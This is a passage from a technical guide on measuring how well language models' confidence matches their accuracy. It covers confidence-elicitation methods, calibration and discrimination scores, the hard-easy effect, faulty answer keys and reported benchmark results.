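| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | – | 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | – | – | 0.76 | – |

The measures within a row differ somewhat between studies. Cacioli used the entropy of the first token. Wang and Zhang used the SelfCheckGPT method for their agreement score. Meyer and colleagues had no token probabilities, so their P(True) is a number that the model generated as text in a second call.

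In the first two studies, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated percentages did, but Meyer and colleagues found stated percentages very informative. They tested newer commercial models, which may well be better at stating their confidence. However, they had only 99 questions per model and eight or nine errors, so a few different errors could noticeably change the scores. They also found that automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong. A correct answer marked wrong looks like an overconfident one, so a tester should check apparent errors by hand before attributing them to the model.

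Repeated sampling did badly in Cook and Song's study and fairly well in Wang and Zhang's. This may be because Cook and Song used less randomness, which makes samples more alike, or because their tasks involved choosing a label instead of recalling a fact. Cacioli reports a score of 0.999 for ten samples, but that method counted how many samples were correct. This requires an answer key, so the method can't be used to decide whether to trust a new answer.

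In Wang and Zhang's study, averaging a model's stated percentages over several runs consistently improved discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and often improved calibration. Qwen3-30B got about 35% right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Its expected calibration error (ECE), a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 58 percentage points with one stated percentage and 27 with the average of five. The ECE fell to 13 when the model had to divide 100% among several candidate answers in each of the five runs.

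The method with the best-calibrated values may not be the best one for choosing which answers to check. Cook and Song got their lowest average ECE, 0.150, by having the model answer and then choose from five phrases between "Not at all confident" and "Completely confident". Total token probability had a higher ECE, 0.223, but was much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with a discrimination score of 0.76 against 0.64 for the phrases.

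### Higher confidence in its own answers

Chat models receive conversations marked up with a chat template, which shows which text came from the user and which from the assistant. The template is unrelated to the layout of the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) investigated whether chat templates contribute to poor calibration after post-training.

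The study used six open-weight models: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. For each, it compared the pretrained model, the post-trained model without the chat markup, and the post-trained model with it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, post-training increased the ECE of the token probabilities by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the markup added another 2.7. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 points with post-training and a further 1.1 with the markup.

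The researchers then tested whether presenting an answer as the model's own makes the model more confident in it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU they did this for all four options of every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong.

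All three methods gave higher confidence when the answer was in the assistant's turn. These are averages over the six models on MMLU:

| Method | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn (points) | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's message | ECE, pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Seven-step verbal scale | 26.8 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

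The abstract's figure of "up to 26%" is for the verbal scale and means percentage points. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B on that scale to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B. Models' confidence in the four options of a question should total 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% in the user's message.

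The effect also appeared on two other benchmarks, with an average difference of 10 to 20 points on GSM8K (mathematics problems) and 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The difference was 8 to 20 points on an open-ended version of MMLU. GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed differences of 8 to 22 points on MMLU. Models' tendency to defer to users can't explain the effect, because it would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

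Their remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for confidence. It requires no retraining and works with closed models. As the table shows, it brought the verbal scale's error below that of the pretrained models, but it recovered only about half of what P(True) had lost in post-training.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the MMLU answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The researchers measured ECE, the Brier score (the average squared error of the confidence values) and average confidence, but not AUROC, so it is less clear how much the remedy helps to pick out wrong answers. The prompts also differed slightly, as one used "your answer" and the other "the answer". A tester can check the remedy on answers the model actually gave, using the same phrase in both prompts.

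### Stated confidence and internal signals in 30 models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used eight classification tasks, capping the larger sets at 200 examples each, and two tasks with free-form answers. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. For classification, the researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option.

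Across individual questions, the average correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it assigned to its answer was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers first averaged confidence over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. A model's average stated confidence can therefore look reasonable even though its stated confidence in a particular answer is only weakly related to the probability it assigned.

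Post-trained models had a slightly higher correlation than pretrained ones, 0.172 against 0.118, though this difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. In many post-trained models, both the ratings and the token probabilities bunched near the top of their scales, and a high correlation is hard to achieve with so little variation.

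Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the models' confidence ratings, but the ratings then followed the token probabilities less closely. Instructing the models to reflect those probabilities in their ratings made no significant difference. Asking for a rating had little effect on the token probabilities, so a tester can collect both in the same run.

For free-form answers, the researchers compared the ratings with semantic entropy computed from five samples. The two were more strongly related for trivia than for questions about a conversation. Their formula averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size, so the shares in the *Jungle Book* example would give 1.34 instead of 0.90. Entropy values from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same formula.

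A low correlation doesn't show which value is wrong, because token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. Weak ratings can still be useful. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues took 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. Weighting the answers by stated confidence gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% when every answer had an equal vote.

### Where stated confidence comes from

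A model could produce a confidence rating in at least two ways: by computing it when asked, or by using an estimate it formed while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second. The study found that information about confidence appears in the model's internal activity during answering, before any request for a rating, and that the model stores it and retrieves it later. This information predicts the rating better than token probabilities alone, so a stated percentage doesn't just restate those probabilities.

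A model can hold information about whether its answer is right and still state an inaccurate confidence. Cacioli trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.84, compared with 0.55 for the percentages the model stated. According to Cacioli's summary of related work, Miao and Ungar found that models represent accuracy and stated confidence in unrelated directions of their internal activity, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. These results suggest that much of the error arises when the model puts its internal signal into words.

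*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, another small model, with prompts based on 450 short stories about, for example, a pencil in one of three boxes. In 300 of the stories, the clues left more than one answer possible. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these cases when it answered in a sentence and in 27% when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of them.

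The last figure may overstate the problem. The model had to give the rating without first writing an answer, so a 5 could reflect high confidence that the question had no definite answer.

The researchers then looked for internal features that make the model's wording more certain or uncertain. Certain wording came from a broad set of features that were active in both kinds of story, while uncertain wording depended on a small, separate set. Amplifying 20 of the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. Suppressing them in stories where the model had hedged correctly removed the hedges entirely. This model seems to use certain wording by default and to hedge only when those features are active enough. The same intervention changed just 1 of 241 wrong ratings of 5, so correcting the wording of a model's answers may not change its numerical confidence.

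### Turning hedges into numbers

To check whether an answer's wording matches the model's confidence, the tester has to put both on the same scale. One way is a table that gives each hedge a fixed value, based either on human ratings or on how often answers with that hedge are right. The second kind of table measures accuracy, not how certain a phrase sounds, so it can't show whether wording is overconfident.

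When researchers convert confidence phrases to numbers, part of any calibration error they measure comes from the numbers they chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced their seven phrases evenly from 0% to 100%, so "very low" counts as 0%. Cook and Song's five phrases run from 20% to 100%, so "Not at all confident" counts as 20%.

People also differ over what such words mean. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes colleagues who agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but meant anything from 20% to 80% by it. Even official definitions of "likely" vary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for probabilities of at least 66%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. A tester who assigns one number to "likely" should repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher number. If the conclusion changes, the evidence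 is too weak to support it.

A table of hedges also misses context. "May" lowers the certainty of "this may be legal" but not of "you may record the call", where it gives permission. Recent studies therefore have a language model, the judge, read the whole answer and score its *decisiveness*. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would give a claim from its wording alone. In *MetaFaith* (2025), the judge splits the answer into separate claims and scores each from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the judge examples with scores taken from studies of how people perceive hedges. The judge approximates an average reader, so its scores don't show how much readers disagree.

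### Scoring faithful wording

Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score that compares decisiveness with the model's confidence in each claim. They measured confidence by how often repeated samples contradict the claim. For one answer,

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

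If six of ten samples support a claim and the model states it flatly, the decisiveness is 1, the confidence is 0.6 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If the model writes "probably" and the judge scores the decisiveness as 0.7, faithfulness rises to 0.9. The claim's truth doesn't affect the score, so a model that flatly states the same false answer every time gets a perfect score.

A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average faithfulness just by stating everything without hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore divide the claims into equal ranges of confidence, average the faithfulness within each range, and then average those results. They call this score conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, because its wording is faithful when its confidence is high and unfaithful when its confidence is low.

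Without special instructions, the tested models scored close to 0.5 because they answered decisively even when they were uncertain. Asking them to express uncertainty produced some hedges, but these often didn't match the models' confidence in their answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and interprets a score of 0.5 as meaning that a model's wording is independent of its confidence.

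That interpretation fits a model that never hedges, but not one that hedges every claim equally. If every claim had a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap would be 0.25 and the cMFG would be 0.75, but readers still couldn't tell from the wording which claims are doubtful. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model hedges in the right places. The tester should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which would reveal uniform hedging.

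Models that write out their reasoning often have confidence values in a narrow band, which leaves many of the equal ranges empty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* therefore uses a variant, cMFG*, that weights ranges by width instead of equally.

The result also depends on how the tester measures confidence. *MetaFaith* uses agreement among samples because other measures matched decisiveness poorly in early trials. That is a questionable reason, since the test is supposed to measure how well wording matches confidence. A tester should choose the confidence measure before using it to judge the wording, for example by its AUROC on questions with known answers.

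### Choosing a method

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a model's stated confidence on examples from the intended task before relying on it. The same test makes sense for every method here. The confidence values should vary, and they should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

| Situation | Method to try first | Calls per answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and a fixed list of answers | Probability of each complete answer on the list | 1 | Answers that share tokens; an opening word before the answer |
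| Token probabilities and free text | P(True), with the answer in the user's message | 2 | The model repeats its own mistake when judging |
| Text only, small budget | Stated percentages for several candidates that add up to 100% | 1 | Values bunched near the top |
| Text only, larger budget | The same percentages, averaged over about five runs | 5 | Sensitivity to the wording of the request |
| Text only, possible ambiguity in the question | Semantic entropy, before and after specifying a reading | 10–20, plus grouping | A repeated error looks like certainty |
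| A test of faithful wording | Agreement on each claim, compared with a judge model's decisiveness score | 5–10, plus judging | Uniform hedging can score well |

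## Scoring calibration

To score calibration, a tester needs a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each answer and a mark of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The confidence can be assigned, stated or implied, as long as every value is the same kind. The choice of score matters because two common scores can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Here is an invented set of 20 answers, in which the model stated one of three confidence levels each time:

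| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +25 points |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | 67% | +13 points |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −15 points |
| All (mean 83.5%) | 20 | 14 | 70% | +13.5 points |

### The gap between confidence and accuracy

A *reliability diagram* is a plot of this table. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws one point for each bin, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. In the example, the 95% point lies well below the diagonal and the 60% point lies above it. The three points are at nearly the same height, so accuracy barely rises with confidence.

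Mean overconfidence reduces the diagram to one number:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy = 0.835 − 0.70 = 0.135

Underconfidence in one bin can cancel overconfidence in another, so a model can score 0 here and still be badly calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by ignoring the direction of each gap. It weights the gap in each bin b by the bin's share of the answers, n_b/N:

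ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.195, so the model's confidence in a bin differs from its accuracy there by an average of 19.5 percentage points. The tester also has to report mean overconfidence, because ECE doesn't show whether the confidence is too high or too low.

Some benchmarks report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. They square the gaps, average them with the same weights and take the square root, so large gaps count for more. The RMS error is 0.203 in the example. With the same bins, it is never smaller than the ECE, so a tester shouldn't compare one model's RMS error with another's ECE.

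### Brier score and log score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and its mark y:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The sum for all 20 answers is 5.005, and dividing it by 20 gives a score of 0.250. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

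When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Part | Formula | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (n_b/N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² | 0.041 | Calibration error, so lower is better despite the name |
| Resolution | Σ (n_b/N) × (accuracy_b − accuracy)² | 0.001 | How much accuracy differs between bins; higher is better |
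| Uncertainty | accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.210 | Depends only on how many answers are right |

Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error. Resolution is close to zero here because all three bins have an accuracy near 70%. Most of the score comes from the uncertainty term, which makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. For example, a model that gets 95% right and always states 95% has a Brier score of 0.0475, while one that gets 70% right and always states 70% has a score of 0.21, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

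The log score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the answer is right, p is the model's confidence, and if it is wrong, p is 1 minus that confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. Language models often state 100%, so testers have to cap the values, for example at 99.9%. The choice of cap can then change which model scores best. The log score suits uses where a confident error would be disastrous, but the Brier score is easier to handle for routine comparisons.

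With either of these scores, a model gets its best expected result by giving the probability it really assigns. ECE doesn't have this property.

### Why calibration needs a measure of discrimination

AUROC, the discrimination score from the comparison of confidence methods, uses only the order of the confidence values. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

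AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

The example has 14 × 6 = 84 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 25 of them and the same confidence in 32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (25 + 16)/84 = 0.49. Using these confidences to choose which answers to check would work about as well as choosing at random.

If the model had stated "70%" for every answer, the ECE would be 0 and the Brier score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Both are better than before, yet the user would learn nothing about which answers to doubt. A third model might state 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one:

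| Confidence in the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 60%, as in the first table | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.49 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.43 | 0.187 | 1.00 |

The third model ranks last on ECE, even though a user could find all its errors by checking the answers it marked 50%. Its fault is also easier to fix. A developer who notices the pattern can use a conversion table to change 60% to nearly 100% and 50% to nearly 0%, whereas no table can separate right answers from wrong ones when a model marks every answer 70%.

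A test report should therefore cover both calibration and discrimination by giving accuracy, mean overconfidence, ECE with its bins, and AUROC. The Brier score is a useful addition because it depends on both properties, but it can't replace the separate figures.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Measured overconfidence depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses before carrying it out. Five were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The other six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer versions.

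The models stated the probability that their answer was right or, for multiple-choice questions, the probability of each option. Michael and colleagues report 88% confidence and 79% accuracy overall. Weighting each test's results by its number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same 9-point gap. The table shows averages over the 11 models, calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

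| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance test) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers, about half of them false) | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval (predicting a person's age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
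| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |

Psychologists have observed this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Difficulty depends on the model. Four models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right, and one of them, o3, was underconfident by 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B got 34% of the same puzzles right, with an average confidence of 89%.

These tests differ in format and subject as well as in difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to isolate it. The prompt gives a person's sex and the age they have reached, and the model predicts their age at death and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual probability. The models' estimates averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and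 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

The researchers also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, and a slope of 0 means it follows difficulty fully. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The average slope was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models. The reasoning models also had a much lower ECE on this test (0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models).

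Some reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage on LifeEval. An automated judge found strong evidence that they recalled specific values from the life tables in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall can't be the whole explanation for good calibration, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 still had ECEs of only 0.04 and 0.07 on the responses in which the judge found no evidence of it. Claude Sonnet 4's good results on LifeEval didn't carry over to HaluEval, where the prompt presented the given answers as the model's own. There it stated an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% of the answers were true.

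The hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, follows arithmetically if a model's confidence changes less with difficulty than its accuracy does, so it requires no special psychological cause. A model that always states 80% will be 30 points overconfident on a test where it gets 50% right, and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that three older models adjusted their confidence to difficulty even less than people do.

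One test at one level of difficulty can't establish that a model is overconfident in general. The tester should include easy, medium and hard questions and report each group separately. The tester should measure difficulty using something other than the answers under test, such as other models' accuracy on the same questions. Otherwise chance errors will put some questions into the hard group and make the model look overconfident there.

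In a study published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues asked for a different kind of estimate, the number of questions in a set that the model would get right. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel for Carnegie Mellon University, describes the study. People and four chatbots predicted their scores on tasks such as trivia, American football results and recognizing hand-drawn sketches, then estimated their scores again afterwards. Both tended to predict scores that were too high. People then lowered their estimates, while the chatbots, if anything, tended to raise theirs. On average, Gemini predicted that it would recognize 10.03 of 20 sketches, recognized 0.93, and then estimated that it had recognized 14.40.

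Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years with successive versions of the chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on a single release, though all those versions are now old. A model can be overconfident in its individual answers and still underestimate its total score, so a tester shouldn't substitute one kind of estimate for the other.

### Bins and small samples

In the 20-answer example, putting the 80% and 60% answers into one bin reduces the ECE from 0.195 to 0.135, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. Wide bins can hide errors this way, while narrow bins contain few answers, so their results are more affected by chance. The placement of bin edges also matters, because models tend to state round numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence values were multiples of 5%. With ten equal bins, a stated 80% falls exactly on an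 edge, so the tester has to decide which bin it belongs to. Michael and colleagues gave answers at exactly 100% their own bin.

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the share of right answers in a bin varies by chance. If such a model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 11 points. The gap shrinks to about 4 points with a hundred answers and about 1 point with a thousand.

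A tester can use a simulation to estimate how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance. The tester keeps the confidence values, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, calculates the ECE, and repeats this many times. For the 20 answers in the example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.11, more than half of the measured 0.195.

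The evidence for overconfidence in the example comes almost entirely from the answers given at 95% confidence. If each of those ten answers had a 95% chance of being right, seven or fewer would be right only about 1% of the time. If each of the six answers given at 80% had an 80% chance of being right, four or fewer would be right 34% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of overconfidence.

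### Wrong answer keys and selected questions

Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly with 99% confidence has a measured accuracy of 90% and appears overconfident by 9 points. A key that lists only one of several right answers has the same effect.

Incorrect reference answers are a concern for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partially replicated the finding.

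The organizers' selection process may have made the problem worse. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page *Humanity's Last Exam*, human reviewers considered a question only after several frontier models had failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. A question with a wrong answer key is likely to pass, because every model's answer will probably be marked wrong.

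Selecting questions that models fail also makes those models look overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 20% of the questions it answers at 80% confidence. A test made up of only those failures would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The distortion should be smaller for newer models that weren't used to select the questions, although they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

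Faulty marking can have even larger effects. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) collected 24,000 answers from four models and reported an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2, with 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. They compare this to unskilled people's tendency to overrate themselves. But Kimi K2's accuracy was only 6.6% on HellaSwag, one of the four tests, where choosing the most plausible of four endings by random guessing would get 25%. A fault in reading or marking the answers seems more likely than such poor performance.

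The confidence values also look doubtful. Ghosh and Panday give Claude Haiku 4.5 a mean confidence of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0, but the largest standard deviation possible with that mean on a scale from 0 to 100 is 34.7. Before calculating any score, a tester should check that accuracy isn't below chance and that every confidence value lies within the scale.

### Abstentions and long answers

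When a model declines to answer a question, it gives no confidence value to score, so calibration scores cover only the questions it answered, which may be the easier ones for it. Leaving out the declined questions can also change accuracy greatly. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's accuracy rises from 22% to 46% when only answered questions count, while o4-mini's stays at 24%. The tester should report the share of questions answered, along with accuracy on all questions and on answered questions alone.

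Dropping hedged answers is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Suppose a program can't process answers that contain "maybe", and these are the four at 60% in the example. The other 16 have an average confidence of 89% and an accuracy of 69%, so measured overconfidence rises from 13.5 to 21 points. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them, but that is too few to matter among tens of thousands. They also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which had a larger effect, reducing the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

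A long answer may contain ten claims. If each has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. A model that states 90% confidence in the whole answer is well calibrated if the tester scores the share of correct claims, but far too confident if one error makes the answer wrong. The prompt has to specify whether the model should estimate the share of claims that are correct or the chance that all of them are.

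Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem but introduces others. Claims in one answer often fail together, for example when a model has confused two people with the same name, so ten claims from each of 20 answers provide less evidence than one claim from each of 200. To estimate the margin of error, the tester should therefore resample whole answers instead of single claims. Obvious statements can also raise the accuracy of an answer whose main point is wrong, so it helps to give the claims that directly answer the question their own score. Claim-by-claim scoring cannot detect a missing caveat, because it marks only what the answer says.

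### Where current models stand

Frontier models have become much more accurate since early 2025. Their calibration has improved less consistently, and part of the apparent improvement follows automatically from higher accuracy.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark of that name and found low accuracy and poor calibration in the leading models. Scale Labs reports early results of less than 10% accuracy, with RMS calibration errors above 80%, calculated from the models' stated confidence. By late 2026, the most accurate of the 55 models on the leaderboard got 54.8% right with an RMS error of 39%, while the least accurate got 2.7% right with an error of 89%.

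If a model stated 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers. That error would be 97% at the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard and 45% at the highest, a fall of 52 points. Actual calibration error differs by 50 points between the bottom and the top of the leaderboard, so rising accuracy alone could explain nearly all of that difference.

Models with similar accuracy also differ widely in calibration. The models in second and third place got 46.50% and 46.44% right, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of about 54%, so the third-place model did little better. Another model had only 20.3% accuracy but an error of 34%, lower than the leader's, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

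*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found significantly lower calibration errors on this benchmark for those two models than for their predecessors. In February 2026, *Humanity's Last Exam* reported calibration errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

All these figures come from questions chosen for their difficulty, where the hard-easy effect makes overconfidence most likely. They show how models behave near the limits of their knowledge and probably overstate the problem for everyday questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on the exam as one of the six tests in the organisation's index of high-risk behaviour. This puts a lot of weight on one very hard set of questions.

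Benchmarks that penalize errors test whether a model acts on its doubts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. If c is the number of correct answers, i incorrect, p partially correct and a the number of abstentions, the main scores are:

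net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. A model can have a low rate even when most of its answers are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates at launch, 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

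The best net score was 4.8 when the benchmark launched in November 2025, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro soon afterwards and attributes it mainly to the model's accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in a later edition in September. The top score on the revised leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October, is 54. This isn't comparable with the earlier scores because the revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

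Combining the published scores shows how models reached these results. The shares below are approximate, because they come from rounded figures.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
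| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Accuracy rose by 18 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but the hallucination rate didn't fall. It was 81% for GPT-5 and works out at about 86% for GPT-5.5. The newer model scored better because it answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline the ones it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, but it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers but also far fewer wrong ones, with a hallucination rate of 11%.

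Which of these two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 point per error, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 8. If the penalty were 3 points and each model's answers stayed the same, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by more than 40.

Neither score measures calibration directly, because the answers come without probabilities. A model can also easily lower its hallucination rate by abstaining. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably answered almost no questions. A model that never answered would have a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at the launch. The hallucination rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered.

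## Testing whether an answer keeps ambiguity open

Calculating a calibration score requires marking each answer right or wrong. But a question like "Is it legal to record a phone call?" has no single right answer, because it depends on where the callers are.

Suppose 60% of the people who ask are in places where "Yes, if one party consents" is right with a probability of 0.95. The other 40% are in places where it is right with a probability of 0.10. These numbers are invented. The share of askers for whom the answer is right is

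0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61

A model that states 95% confidence is therefore 34 percentage points too confident when averaged over everyone who asks, although it is perfectly calibrated for the larger group. The model may have learned the law well, but it answers as if everyone lived in the same kind of place, and the score counts this unstated ambiguity as overconfidence.

Lowering the stated confidence to 61% would remove the measured overconfidence without helping anyone. The figure would be 34 points too low for the larger group and 51 points too high for the smaller one. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much more the model gains by finding out where the user is:

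| What the model does | Mean overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| States 95% to everyone | +34 points | 0.35 |
| States 61% to everyone | 0 | 0.24 |
| Finds out the location and states 95% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 |

A tester can check how much overconfidence comes from ambiguity by asking each question again with the missing detail filled in. If the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks, ambiguity probably caused part of it. Any remaining gap has another cause, such as missing knowledge.

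### Collecting questions and listing their readings

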